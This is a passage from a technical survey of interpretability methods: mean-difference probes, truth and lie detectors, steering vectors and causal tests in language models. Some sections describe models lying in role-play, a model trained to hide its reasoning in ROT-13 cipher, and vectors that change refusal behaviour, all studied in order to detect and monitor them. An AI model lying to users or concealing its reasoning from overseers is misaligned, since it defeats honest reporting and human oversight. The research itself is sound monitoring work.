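A word list is useful when nobody knows in advance what a difference contains. A researcher who has decided what the two sides stand for, such as true and false statements, can instead use the mean difference as a detector. It measures how strongly new text expresses the concept, including text the model is writing.

### From a vector to a classifier

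Let $\mu^+$ and $\mu^-$ be the average activations over examples with and without the concept, so that the mean difference is $m = \mu^+ - \mu^-$. The score of a new activation $h$ is $m \cdot h$, and the simplest threshold lies halfway between the two averages:

$$m \cdot \Big(h - \frac{\mu^+ + \mu^-}{2}\Big) > 0$$

A threshold halfway between the two classes' average scores puts $h$ in the class whose average is nearer. It takes no training, but it may be wrong for texts on another topic or of another length. Many studies therefore report AUROC, which measures only how well the scores rank the examples, so anyone who wants to use the detector still has to set a threshold.

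The usual alternative is logistic regression, which looks for weights $w$ and a constant $b$ that make $\sigma(w \cdot h + b)$ match the labels. Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, explain why the two methods can give different directions. Suppose that an activation is $T(2, 0) + F(3, 3)$, where $T$ is $+1$ for true statements and $-1$ for false ones, and $F$ is another feature that is $+1$ or $-1$ independently of truth. $F$ averages out of the mean difference, which is $(4, 0)$, but not out of a single activation, whose score is

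$$(4, 0) \cdot h = 8T + 12F$$

The sign of the score depends only on $F$, so the classifier is right half the time. Logistic regression finds the direction $(1, -1)$, along which $F$ contributes $3 - 3 = 0$ and the score is $2T$. This score classifies perfectly, although $(1, -1)$ isn't the direction in which truth moves the activation.

Multiplying the mean difference $m$ by $\Sigma^{-1}$, where $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix within the classes, also corrects for such interference. In the example, with a little noise added so that $\Sigma$ has an inverse, this too gives roughly $(1, -1)$. This method is linear discriminant analysis, which dates from 1936. Marks and Tegmark prove that logistic regression finds the same direction given unlimited data and normally distributed classes with equal covariance.

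The result can reverse on other texts. If $F$ no longer varies but a new feature $G$ adds $(0, 3G)$, the score along $(1, -1)$ becomes $2T - 3G$, which depends more on $G$ than on $T$, while the plain mean difference gives $8T$. The corrected version and logistic regression therefore suit new examples from the same source as the training data, where the same disturbances recur. The plain mean difference is often safer elsewhere. It also needs less data, because the correction requires estimating $\Sigma$, which has about 13 million separate entries for activations with 5,120 dimensions. Marks and Tegmark use the correction only when the test statements come from the training dataset. On other datasets, the plain mean difference was about as accurate as logistic regression for the LLaMA-2 models with 13 and 70 billion parameters, but less accurate for the one with 7 billion.

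### Representation reading

In *Representation Engineering*, Zou, Phan and colleagues (2023) apply PCA to differences between activations produced under contrasting instructions. To find a direction for honesty, for example, they give a chat model the same text twice, once with an instruction to be honest and once with an instruction to be dishonest. They subtract one set of activations from the other at each token of the response, flip the sign of every other difference, and take the first principal component, which they call the reading vector. They score a new activation by its inner product with this vector.

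The sign flips matter because PCA subtracts the average first, which would otherwise remove exactly what the differences have in common. With half of them flipped, the average is close to zero, and the variance along a direction $\theta$ of length 1 is

$$(\theta \cdot m)^2 + \text{Var}(\theta \cdot d)$$

where $d$ is an unflipped difference and $m$ the average of these. The first term favours the mean difference. The second favours whatever varies most from pair to pair, and if it is large enough, PCA can return a distractor, as it did in Farquhar and colleagues' experiments. When the experimenter knows which side is which, the mean difference avoids this risk.

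To find a direction for a concept such as truthfulness, Zou and colleagues ask the model how much truthfulness a text contains and record the activation just before it answers. They apply PCA to the differences between activations for unlabelled texts to get a "reading vector", and use labels only to choose its sign and the layer. They tested this on TruthfulQA with the chat versions of LLaMA-2. With the largest model, picking the answer choice with the highest probability was right 29.9% of the time, while picking with reading vectors was right 65.9–69.8% of the time.

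They conclude that larger models often knowingly give answers that they represent as false. This goes beyond the evidence, because a popular misconception can be probable text even if the model wouldn't assert it when asked. When they had the model rate each answer's truthfulness in words, its accuracy rose to 59.2%, which closes about three quarters of the gap. But in the smallest model, such ratings were right only 32.2% of the time, compared with 55.0–58.9% for the reading vectors, so its activations did contain information that simple questions did not bring out.

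### Comparing detectors on 500 concepts

These studies each looked at a few concepts. *AXBENCH* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared methods on 500 concepts at each of two layers in the instruction-tuned Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. The concepts came from automatically written descriptions of SAE features. For each concept, GPT-4o-mini wrote 72 positive examples, which worked the concept into answers to ordinary instructions. The 72 negative examples were Gemma's responses to other instructions. The test set had about 72 further examples per concept, some of which used a related word in the wrong sense. For river banks, this could be a response about a savings bank.

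To test steering, Wu and colleagues added each vector to Gemma's activations while it answered new instructions. A language model then gave each answer three ratings from 0 to 2, for how well it included the concept, followed the instruction and read fluently. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings.

| Method | Detection (AUROC) | Steering (0–2) |
|---|---|---|
| Mean difference | 0.942 | 0.239 |
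| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| ReFT-r1, one vector trained for both tasks | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| SAE feature chosen with labels | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Word counts | 0.914 | – |
| Vector trained only to steer | 0.912 | 0.026 |
| PCA on random pair differences | 0.712 | 0.127 |
| SAE feature chosen by its description | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| PCA on positive examples | 0.652 | 0.105 |
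| Two gradient-based attribution methods | 0.426, 0.246 | – |
| Fine-tuning, three variants | – | 0.615–0.741 |

The first three methods don't differ significantly in detection. A classifier that only counts words scored 0.914, so most of these concepts are easy to recognise from vocabulary. GPT-4o-mini wrote the positive training examples and Gemma wrote the negative ones, so part of each mean difference may represent the difference between the two models' writing styles. This can't fully explain the test scores, since GPT-4o-mini also wrote the examples with the wrong sense of a word.

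SAEs did poorly mainly because the descriptions of their features were a poor basis for choosing which feature to use. Choosing the feature by its performance on the labelled examples raised the score from 0.695 to 0.917, still below the mean difference. The low score for PCA on pair differences isn't evidence against Zou and colleagues' honesty procedure, because AxBench formed the pairs at random.

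Rare concepts are harder to detect. Wu and colleagues added 3,600 negative examples, so that about 1% of the texts contained the concept. They measured F1, which is high only if a detector finds most of the positive examples and raises few false alarms. In one of the four settings, F1 fell from 0.92 to 0.71 for the mean difference and from 0.78 to 0.18 for PCA on random pairs.

For steering, prompting was better on average than every method that edits activations. The mean difference did better than the linear probe, although the two were equally good at detection.

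### Activation values and gradients

In *Gradients for Interventions and Activation Values for Detection*, Drechsel and Herbold (2026) tested whether steering improves when it uses differences between gradients instead of activations. A gradient describes how a small change to an activation would affect the model's loss on a given next word. For gender, each contrast is a passage that continues with either "she" or "he". One can average the differences between the activations at the two pronouns, or between the two pronouns' gradients at the position just before the pronoun.

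In Drechsel and Herbold's tests across 15 tasks and ten models with up to 9 billion parameters, the mean difference of activation values was the best detector. Gradients of the model's weights worked best for changing the probability of the target word. Activation gradients had roughly twice the effect of activation values, but this advantage largely disappeared when all layers were used instead of one selected layer. SAE features had the weakest effect.

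Part of the reason may be the position at which the two versions differ. Their activations are identical before the pronoun, so a mean difference of activation values has to be taken at the pronoun itself, while steering has to act before the model writes it. Detection is also easier at the pronoun, since the pronoun is already in the input. Drechsel and Herbold doubt that position explains everything, because selecting SAE features from the earlier position raised the features' average effect only from 0.050 to 0.075.

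The study agrees with AxBench that mean differences detect concepts better than SAE features do. It suggests that mean differences steer weakly partly because they use activation values rather than gradients. It didn't test prompting, so it doesn't change AxBench's conclusion that prompting steers best.

### Following a concept through encoded reasoning

A detector can also start from a single phrase. In *Unsupervised decoding of encoded reasoning using language model interpretability*, Fang and Marks (2025) fine-tuned a 70-billion-parameter reasoning model to write its reasoning in ROT-13, a cipher that shifts each letter by 13 places, while still answering in English. They gave it 50 questions that take several steps to answer. For example, to name the capital of the US state where the first American woman in space was born, the model has to identify Sally Ride and then California.

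For each such intermediate step, they took the activation at the end of the plain English phrase, here "Sally Ride", and subtracted activations for random words to remove what all phrases share. They then measured the cosine similarity between this concept vector and the activations during the encoded reasoning. The similarity peaked where the cipher text mentioned the concept, so a vector made from English also picked out the concept in cipher text. The contrast with randomly chosen positions was clearest around layer 20.

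Fang and Marks treat this as a supplement to their main experiment, in which the logit lens recovered much of the reasoning without a list of concepts to look for. They don't report how often the concept vectors would give false positives. The test is also fairly easy, because the model learned the cipher from translations of its own English reasoning and may have kept its English representations in the middle layers. Fang and Marks warn that a code that emerged through reinforcement learning might not match English as closely.

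### Truth and negation

Truth is a harder concept to detect, since true and false statements can use almost the same words. Marks and Tegmark built datasets of simple statements that the models were unlikely to get wrong, such as "The city of [city] is in [country]", translations of Spanish words, and comparisons of numbers. They also made versions with "not", "and" and "or". They recorded the activations at the full stop, where the model seems to combine information about the whole sentence.

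Tests showed that the directions represent something more general than the probability or topic of the text. In the 70-billion-parameter LLaMA-2, truth and probability had a correlation of 0.85 for the statements about cities but −0.63 for their negations, because "France" is the most probable country after "The city of Paris is not in". Probes trained to separate probable from improbable text did worse than chance on some of the truth datasets. In the two larger models, probes trained only on number comparisons classified more than 95% of the Spanish translations correctly.

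Levinstein and Herrmann found that a probe trained on affirmative statements fails on statements with "not". Marks and Tegmark found a possible reason when they plotted activations from the 13-billion-parameter model. In early layers, the direction from false to true for negated statements was opposite to the one for affirmative statements. The two directions became perpendicular in later layers and eventually aligned.

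Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, explain the failure with two directions. Let $T$ be $+1$ for true statements and $-1$ for false ones, and let $p$ be $+1$ for affirmative statements and $-1$ for negated ones. They approximate an activation as

$$h = \mu + T\,t_G + Tp\,t_P$$

where $\mu$ is the average for the topic and type of statement, $t_G$ is a general truth direction, and $t_P$ is one that reverses under negation. The product $Tp$ is $+1$ if the claim would be true without the "not", a feature that Schouten and Bloem also found. The mean difference between true and false statements is then

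$$2(t_G + t_P) \text{ for affirmative statements}, \qquad 2(t_G - t_P) \text{ for negated ones}$$

If $t_G$ and $t_P$ are perpendicular, the cosine similarity between these two vectors is

$$\frac{|t_G|^2 - |t_P|^2}{|t_G|^2 + |t_P|^2}$$

This is −0.6 if $t_P$ is twice as long as $t_G$, 0 if they are equally long, and 0.6 if $t_G$ is twice as long. One would expect the rotation that Marks and Tegmark saw if $t_P$ is longer than $t_G$ in early layers and shorter in late ones.

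The remedy is to train on equal numbers of affirmative and negated statements. The average of the two mean differences is $2t_G$, so $t_P$ cancels. Bürger and colleagues built a classifier on this direction for LLaMA3-8B, with a second direction to adjust the threshold for negation. They compared its accuracy with that of logistic regression and CCS on the same kind of balanced data:

| Test | Two directions | Logistic regression | CCS |
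|---|---|---|---|
| Statements on new topics | 93.9% | 94.5% | 82.3% |
| Statements with "and" or "or" | 75.1% | 70.2% | 69.7% |
| Lies and honest replies in role-play | 95% | 79% | 73% |

The last test used scenarios such as an estate agent who does or doesn't have a reason to hide termites. The advantage in this test is large, but it was measured on 49 clear lies and 55 honest replies from one model. The published version gives 94% instead of 95%.

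Two directions don't capture all the information about truth in the activations. After Bürger and colleagues removed both, a linear probe could still separate true from false statements about cities, though that probe did not generalize to other topics. *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (2026) similarly reports that a single axis reached an AUROC of 0.938 in a small Qwen model, while a probe using the whole activation reached 0.989. *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that the directions for "is true" and "is false" in 16 models were not exact opposites, as a single axis would require.

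### Detecting lies

Tests of lie detection are easy to get wrong because the prompt that makes a model lie also changes its activations. In *Rift* (2026), a probe trained on lies about geography perfectly separated lies from honest answers about science and history. However, every lie followed a request to play a fiction game, while the honest prompts were short, direct questions. *Rift* acknowledges that the probe may have detected the request rather than the lies. *Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026) notes that detectors tested on an earlier collection of lies, Liars' Bench, often failed to generalize from one kind of lie to another.

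Von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) ran a larger test in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*. They instructed three models to play 15 characters with false beliefs, such as a flat-earther or a medieval physician, and collected 8,916 responses to factual questions, half in character and half from the ordinary assistant. At first, each response followed the prompt that had produced it, so a probe could succeed by recognising the character. They then put both the honest and the false answer after the same character prompt.

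They also tested for three confounds. In one, false answers were more probable than true ones, and in another, the prompt described a character who privately held a false belief. The third was compliance with instructions: when the prompt asked for an answer in square brackets, the correct "(13)" broke the rule and the incorrect "[11]" followed it. Some of the results for Llama 3.3 70B, as AUROC for ranking correct answers above false ones:

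| Contrast used to build the probe | Separate prompts | Same character prompt | Compliance test |
|---|---|---|---|
| True and false facts in a chat | 0.899 | 0.885 | 0.105 |
| Instructions to be honest or untruthful (Zou and colleagues) | 0.921 | 0.824 | 0.069 |
| Honest and deceptive role-play | 0.941 | 0.819 | 0.393 |
| Honest and false answers to one prompt | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.032 |
| Replies to "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 | 0.141 |
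| "No" minus "yes" to "Are you a helpful AI?" | 0.549 | 0.325 | 0.046 |
| New probe | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 |

A score near zero means that the probe ranks the answers in almost exactly the wrong order. So in the compliance test, most of the older probes ranked the answers by whether they followed the instruction. The honesty probe may have done this because its training examples put the same true facts after an instruction to be honest and an instruction to be untruthful. Those facts comply with the first instruction but violate the second.

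The new probe is a logistic regression trained on true and false statements, with and without negation, and on questions for which the prompt demands the wrong answer. For those questions, the true answer is improbable and violates the prompt, so the probe can't use probability or compliance as a proxy for truth. Because the training data were built to remove the compliance confound, the probe's perfect score on that test is unsurprising. Its score of 0.976 under the character prompts is better evidence, since no such characters appeared in training. Other confounds probably remain. On Gemma 4 31B, the "Did you lie?" probe scored almost perfectly on all three confound tests but only 0.171 when both answers followed the same character prompt.

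### True statements and what a model believes

None of these scores shows that a probe tracks what a model believes. Marks and Tegmark point out that their simple, uncontroversial statements can't be used to distinguish truth from widespread belief. Von Klinski and colleagues define a model's default belief behaviourally, as the answer the ordinary assistant consistently gives when it has no reason to lie. They then discard every question on which this answer is wrong, so the truth and the default belief always agree in the remaining data.

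Questions that a model consistently gets wrong would be more informative. A probe that tracks belief should rate the model's mistaken answers as true, so a low score would be evidence that the probe doesn't track belief. A probe that does track belief would be of limited use for checking facts, because it would repeat the model's errors.

A belief should also affect what the model does. Marks and Tegmark tested this by adding their truth directions to the activations of false statements and measuring how far the model moved towards labelling them "TRUE". On their scale, 0 means no effect and 1 means the model labelled false statements true as confidently as it did true ones. In the 13-billion-parameter model, with directions computed from the statements about cities, the mean difference scored 0.77 and logistic regression 0.13, although both classified the test statements about equally well.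 But the mean difference between probable and improbable text scored 0.70, despite being a poor detector of truth. The test statements were Spanish translations, for which truth and probability are almost perfectly correlated, so a large effect on them doesn't show which of the two a direction represents.

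## Testing whether the model uses the direction

Marks and Tegmark's two truth directions could be about equally accurate yet differ greatly in their effect on the model's answers. Accuracy depends only on how the activations are arranged, but the effect also depends on the later layers, which may respond strongly to some directions and hardly at all to others.

### Why a readable direction may do nothing

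*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) points out that accuracy alone can't show which of several equally accurate probe directions the model uses, if it uses any. *Pretty Linear Liars* (Emneby, Yocum and Allen, 2026) explains why linear regression, a common way to fit a probe for a number such as a birth year, can produce a direction that the model doesn't use.

They look at the principal components of the activations one at a time, which works because the components are uncorrelated. With $n$ examples, regression gives a component the weight

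$$w = \frac{c}{\sigma^2 + \lambda/n}$$

where $c$ is the component's covariance with the target, $\sigma^2$ its variance, and $\lambda$ the strength of a penalty on large weights. Plain regression has $\lambda = 0$. A component that has nothing to do with the target still has a small covariance with it in a finite sample, typically about $\sigma\sigma_f/\sqrt{n}$, where $\sigma_f$ is the target's standard deviation. Its weight in plain regression is therefore about $\sigma_f/(\sigma\sqrt{n})$, which grows without limit as $\sigma$ shrinks.

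Suppose there are 8,000 examples and $\sigma_f = 1$. The model uses one component, with variance 1 and covariance 0.5, so its weight is 0.5. There are also 1,000 irrelevant components with a standard deviation of 0.01. Each gets a weight of about 1.1, and together these weights form a vector of length about 35. The probe then points 89° away from the component the model uses. With $\lambda = 8{,}000$, the angle is less than 1°.

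Emneby and colleagues tested this on birth years in Llama-2-7B, using 8,000 prompts that named a person and continued "was born in 19". For a direction $v$ of length 1, they replaced one person's component along $v$ with another's:

$$\tilde h = h_{\text{base}} + (v \cdot h_{\text{source}} - v \cdot h_{\text{base}})\,v$$

If the model uses $v$ for the birth year, the decade it predicts should move towards that of the second person.

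| Direction | Squared error when reading the year | Squared error of the decade after the swap |
|---|---|---|
| Plain regression | 0.067 | 13.7 |
| Regression with a penalty | 0.251 | 7.1 |
| Direction trained on the results of swaps | 0.689 | 6.4 |

The error in the decade is also 13.7 without any swap, so swapping the direction that read the year best had no effect. The direction whose swap had the most effect was the worst at reading the year.

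The comparison favors plain regression because the reading errors were measured on the same examples used to fit the probes, and a probe with 4,096 weights can fit a lot of noise in 8,000 examples. But the pattern also appeared in a small transformer whose data covered every possible sequence of up to eight symbols, so sampling noise can't be the cause there. Emneby and colleagues don't establish where the small covariances come from. They also chose the penalty based on its results in the swaps, so a penalty doesn't replace the intervention.

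The mean difference is closely related to these probes. As $\lambda$ grows, the weights become proportional to the covariance with the target. If the target is a label $f$ that is $+1$ for half the examples and $-1$ for the rest, this covariance is

$$\mathbb{E}[f h] = \tfrac{1}{2}(\mu^+ - \mu^-)$$

which is half the mean difference. The mean difference is thus the limit of regression with a very strong penalty, and it gives little weight to components that hardly vary. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026) describes a probe as the direction from which a concept is easiest to read, and the mean difference as the direction in which activations move when the concept changes. On Waterbirds, a set of bird photographs, its results improved steadily as the direction moved from the first towards the second. However, the swaps in Llama worked best with an intermediate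 penalty, so the mean difference isn't always the best choice. The later layers may also respond only to a confound that it contains.

### Adding and ablating

The two standard interventions are

$$\text{adding: } \tilde h = h + \alpha v \qquad\qquad \text{ablation: } \tilde h = h - (\hat v \cdot h)\,\hat v$$

where $\hat v$ is $v$ scaled to length 1. If $h$ is $(3, 4)$ and $v$ is $(2, 0)$, adding $v$ once gives $(5, 4)$ and ablating it gives $(0, 4)$.

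If adding $v$ produces the expected behaviour and other vectors of the same length don't, the later layers respond to something in $v$. This doesn't show that the model relies on $v$ in ordinary use, because a large $\alpha$ may create activations that no text would produce. If ablating $v$ removes the behaviour, the behaviour depended on that component. If the behaviour persists, the model may have another way to produce it. For example, suppose a model switches to French when either of two components is large. Adding to the first makes it switch, but ablating the first has no effect while the second is large. Ablation can also create unusual activations. If a component is always close to 3, setting it to 0 is as abnormal as setting it to 6.

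Roger measured what information could still be extracted with probes after ablating the mean difference, but ablation can also be used to test how a direction affects the model's behavior. In *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models*, Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2023) ablated a sentiment direction while a model classified film reviews, and the model lost 76% of its above-chance accuracy. Ablating the direction only at commas, where the model seems to store a summary of the preceding clause, caused nearly half as large a loss.

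Patching can help researchers decide where to intervene. Marks and Tegmark asked LLaMA-2-13B whether "The city of Chicago is in Canada" is true, then replaced its activations one at a time with those from the same prompt with "Toronto" in place of "Chicago". Three groups of activations moved the answer towards "TRUE": those at the city's name, those at the end of the statement, and late ones at the position where the model answers. The first group probably represents the city and the third probably represents the answer, so they looked for a representation of truth in the second.

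Ablation needs a control because removing any part of an activation may do some damage. Removing random directions is often too weak a control. In a space of 4,096 dimensions, seven random directions account on average for less than 0.2% of an activation's squared length, while directions built from real activations usually account for much more. *Do Language Models Feel the Sentiment?* (2026) therefore scales down the removal of its seven emotion directions for each example to match the size of a random removal. Even with this control, a drop in sentiment accuracy wouldn't show that the model uses emotion as such, because the emotion directions overlap substantially with sentiment directions.

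Researchers can also test which parts of a direction matter. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) applied the truth probe of Bürger and colleagues to Gemma 2 9B, which they had instructed to give wrong answers about factual statements. They ranked the features of an SAE by how closely each feature's direction aligns with the probe, and separately by how sensitive the model's choice between "True" and "False" is to each feature. The top 100 features in the two rankings had 12 in common, compared with 0.6 expected by chance.

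Ablating 16 features that ranked high on both lists changed the answer for 13% of statements, and ablating 54 changed it for 27%. Ablating the same number of features that ranked high only for the probe changed 6%, and ablating random features changed 1%. When Tiwari and colleagues chose the features on half the data and tested them on the other half, the gap between the first two sets was smaller: features high on both lists changed 12%, probe-only features 8.5%, and random features 1%.

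Part of the result is expected, because features chosen for the answer's sensitivity to them ought to change it more often. The probe's ranking also doesn't account for whether a feature is active on these statements, and ablating an inactive feature changes nothing. When Tiwari and colleagues took activity into account, the features selected using the probe changed 17.6% of answers. The experiment is good evidence against judging a feature's importance by its alignment with a probe, but weaker evidence that the probe mostly reads features the model doesn't use.

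### The first steering experiments

In 2023, researchers introduced activation addition. They ran GPT-2 XL separately on the words "Love" and "Hate" and subtracted the "Hate" activations from the "Love" activations. They added five times the difference before layer 6 while the model continued the text "I hate you because". One continuation was "you're a coward" without the addition and "you're a wonderful person" with it. Subtracting a second prompt preserved the model's abilities better than adding the activations for "Love" alone. The published examples were the best of three attempts, and the researchers searched for an hour without finding a vector that made the model write in French.

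In *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023) averaged over many pairs of prompts instead of relying on one. Both prompts in a pair contained the same multiple-choice question, but one ended with the letter of an answer that showed a behaviour such as flattery, and the other with the letter of an answer that showed its opposite. The researchers took the mean difference in activations at the letter. The effect of the letter cancels out of this mean if the behaviour corresponds to "A" about as often as to "B". They then added the mean difference to the activations at every position after the user's prompt.

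"Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition" tested seven behaviours in the chat versions of Llama 2 with 7 and 13 billion parameters. The vectors had the largest effect at around layers 13 to 15. In the larger model, the average probability of the answer that accepts correction was 0.57 without steering, 0.83 after adding the vector and 0.45 after subtracting it. For the flattering answer, the figures were 0.63, 0.60 and 0.56, so adding the vector didn't make flattery more likely. This doesn't fit the paper's claim that the method steers all seven behaviours consistently. The vectors also changed free-form answers, so they probably encoded more than a preference for certain answer letters. Large multiples of the vectors made the text worse.

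### How far an activation has to turn

Steering tests require knowing what behaviour to expect. A newer test only measures how strongly the rest of the network reacts to a change along a given direction. It relies on a prediction about superposition, in which features overlap and each active one causes small false signals along others. To compute with many features at once, the network has to suppress these false signals without losing the real ones, a kind of error correction. The network should therefore react less to a small change along an arbitrary direction than to one along a feature.

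In 2024, Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, found that small changes to an activation in GPT-2 had little effect on the output. The range of changes with little effect is called an activation plateau. The plateau was shorter along the difference between two real activations than along random directions.

Preliminary experiments in 2026 tried the same with mean differences. The researchers built directions for three contrasts, English and Mandarin, Python and Haskell, and male and female, from 30 matched prompts per class. For example, one prompt was "The sun rises in the", and its partner was the same phrase in Mandarin. They then took ten new prompts from one class and turned each activation towards the other class without changing its length:

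$$h(\alpha) = \cos(\alpha)\,h + \sin(\alpha)\,|h|\,u$$

Here $\alpha$ is the angle, and $u$ is the part of the contrast direction perpendicular to $h$, scaled to length 1. They made this change at layer 2 of Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B and at layer 7 of Qwen 3 1.7B, and measured how far the activation at the second-to-last layer moved.

The contrast directions ended the plateau at much smaller angles than random directions in every combination of model and contrast tested. The random directions were differences between activations on unrelated web texts. They are a stricter baseline than vectors of random numbers because they tend to lie where real activations vary a lot. Directions from SAEs mostly behaved like the random ones, with little difference between features that were active on the prompt, active on the opposite class or chosen at random.

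For English and Mandarin in Gemma, the gap remained when the researchers let the length of the activation change, when they measured the change in the predicted tokens instead of late activations, and when they intervened at layer 8, where the plateaus were less pronounced. In Qwen, turning the activation by about 20° towards Mandarin made about 80% of the output tokens Mandarin, and the late layers reacted most strongly at a similar angle.

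These experiments cover only three broad concepts. A change of language would be expected to have a strong effect because it alters almost every later word, and narrower concepts might not produce such a clear result. The comparison also favours the contrast directions in two ways. First, the experiments moved activations from one class towards the other, where real activations lie, while a random direction may not lead towards any real activations. Second, each contrast direction was an average of 30 differences, while each random direction was a single difference.

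Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, dealt with both problems in a larger study. They started from ordinary web text and added a control that averages 30 random differences. They used 33 contrasts, including tense, sentiment and wealth, and repeated the main test in six models.

They also changed the question, from whether the network is sensitive to a direction to whether it is more sensitive to the direction than to mixtures of it with another. They model the reaction to a change $v$ as

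$$R(v) = F\Big(\sum_i w_i\,|f_i \cdot v|^p\Big)$$

where the $f_i$ are the directions, the $w_i$ say how sensitive the network is to each, and $F$ is some function of the sum. The exponent $p$ determines what happens to mixtures. Take two perpendicular directions to which the network is equally sensitive. To have the same effect as a change along one of them, an even mixture must be larger by a factor of

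$$2^{1/2 - 1/p}$$

This factor is 1 for $p = 2$, so the network treats mixtures like the pure directions. It is 1.05 for $p = 2.3$ and approaches 1.41 as $p$ grows. Error correction for many features requires $p > 2$, because at $p = 2$ the reaction depends on a matrix that can single out no more directions than the activation has dimensions, and superposition involves more features than that.

The average exponent for pairs of contrast directions was 2.42, and the median was 2.30. For principal components, random vectors and averaged random differences, the average was between 2.03 and 2.05. When Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim gradually rotated the contrast directions towards random ones, the exponent fell from about 2.4 to 2.0. Across all the models and variations, the average for contrast directions stayed between 2.24 and 2.63. The effect is consistent but small, since an exponent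 of 2.3 requires a mixture to be only about 5% larger.

SAE directions had an average exponent of 2.28, although in the earlier experiments they were no more potent than random directions. These results are compatible because the exponent adjusts for how sensitive the network is to each direction on its own. The network may respond weakly to an SAE direction and even more weakly to mixtures.

Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim give other possible explanations for plateaus. Training may make networks robust to small disturbances, or later layers may pull unusual activations back towards the region where real ones lie. The preference for contrast directions over their mixtures would still need explaining, but it might not come from error correction. In preliminary searches for directions with a high exponent, they found some that don't otherwise behave like features. They conclude that an exponent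 above 2 is probably necessary for a feature but not sufficient.

### Tracing an added vector through the network

None of this shows which components respond to a vector. *What Drives Representation Steering?* (Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha, 2026) uses activation patching to trace the effect of vectors that make Gemma 2 2B, Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen 3 8B more or less likely to refuse a request. Activation patching usually compares runs on two different prompts. Here both runs process the same text and only one has the added vector, so every difference between them comes from the vector.

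Cheng and colleagues looked at the points where the two runs would continue with different tokens and estimated how much each connection between components contributed to the difference. They then steered the model while holding all but the most important connections at their unsteered values. In Gemma, 900 of 8,790 connections reproduced 85% of the effect on the choice of token. The other two models needed 11% and 8% of their connections. The remaining connections on their own had almost no effect.

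In an attention head, the attention scores determine which earlier positions the head takes information from, and the values determine what it copies from them. To separate these two routes, Cheng and colleagues blocked one at a time and measured how much of the steering effect disappeared, averaged over the three models.

| Blocked route | Loss of steering effect |
|---|---|
| Attention scores | 8.8% |
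| Attention values | 64.0% |
| Direct effect of the vector on attention values | 47.0% |
| Direct effect of the vector on the MLPs | 45.2% |

A short calculation shows how a vector can act through attention without changing the scores. Leaving out rescaling, a head's output at position $i$ is $\sum_j A_{ij} h_j W$, where the weights $A_{ij}$ add up to 1 and the matrix $W$ determines what the head copies. Adding a vector $s$ at every position gives

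$$\sum_j A_{ij}(h_j + s)W = \sum_j A_{ij} h_j W + sW$$

The extra term $sW$ is the same wherever the head attends. The vector could still have worked by redirecting attention, but blocking the scores caused only a small loss, so it mostly didn't.

The term $sW$ can also be easier to read than the mean difference vector. In Llama, the logit lens gave no meaningful words for the vector, but it gave words about refusal and harm for $sW$ in some heads. An unreadable difference may therefore contain information that becomes readable after a later component transforms it. Cheng and colleagues chose their example words from each head's top 20, so the examples look tidier than the full lists.

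Cheng and colleagues could set about 85% of the vector's coordinates to zero in Gemma, 88% in Qwen and 96% in Llama and keep most of the effect, as long as they kept the coordinates with the greatest estimated influence. Dropping 40% at random also did little harm, which suggests that the information is spread redundantly over many coordinates. The researchers also trained two other vectors for the same purpose in Gemma and Llama. These had cosine similarities of only 0.10–0.42 with each other and with the mean difference, but they all worked through largely the same connections.

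The study covers one behaviour at one layer per model, and the tracing used only cases in which steering had succeeded. The results describe how an added vector works, which may differ from how the model refuses without one. Other behaviours and inputs may respond quite differently to steering.

Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues (2026), in *Small Vectors, Big Effects*, obtained a similar result for vectors trained to improve mathematical reasoning. At the second-to-last layer of Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the vector worked mainly through the MLP and left the attention scores almost unchanged. The last-layer vector mostly made solutions begin with "To", and adding this word to the end of the prompt gave about three quarters of the same improvement. An effective vector may therefore do no more than make a particular word more likely.

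### Backtracking in reasoning models

When a reasoning model writes "Wait" in a solution, it is often backtracking, or switching from one line of thought to another. *Understanding Reasoning in Thinking Language Models via Steering Vectors* (2025) reports that adding or subtracting contrast vectors changes how readily models backtrack. In *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models* (2025), Ward, Lin and colleagues used such vectors to investigate where backtracking comes from. They studied the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B and the base model it was fine-tuned from, Llama 3.1 8B.

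They had GPT-4o mark the backtracking in 300 of the reasoning model's solutions. To get the vector, they subtracted the average activation across the solutions as a whole from the average activation shortly before the backtracking. The vector worked best with activations from 8 to 13 tokens before the backtracking, usually near the start of the preceding sentence. They computed it once from the reasoning model's activations and once from the base model's activations on the same text.

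At layer 10, the two vectors had a cosine similarity of 0.74. Both increased backtracking in the reasoning model by a similar amount, but neither made the base model backtrack. Ward and colleagues conclude that the base model already represents something that precedes backtracking, and that fine-tuning taught the model to backtrack in response to it. A probe on the base model could have found the direction, but couldn't have shown that only the reasoning model backtracks in response to it.

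Unlike the last-layer vector of Sinii and colleagues, the vector from the base model doesn't simply make a particular word more likely. The logit lens showed no marked increase for "wait" or "but". Vectors from later layers did promote these words but were less effective. Ward and colleagues also tried adding the overall average activation, vectors for other parts of a solution, and random noise. All had a weaker effect, though noise alone noticeably increased the use of "Wait".

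The direction is a poor detector of backtracking, because it is present in much of the model's reasoning and the model sometimes backtracks without it. This is the reverse of the birth-year probe, which detected its target well but had no effect. Ward and colleagues suspect that the direction is one of several signals that jointly trigger backtracking, but they don't know what it represents.

The experiment used only one pair of models and measured backtracking by counting "wait" and "hmm". A base model might use different words when it backtracks, so the null result for the base model is less certain than the effect on the reasoning model. Adding the vector also can't show how much of the reasoning model's ordinary backtracking depends on this direction. Measuring that would require ablating the direction.

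## When steering is unreliable and many directions have the same effect

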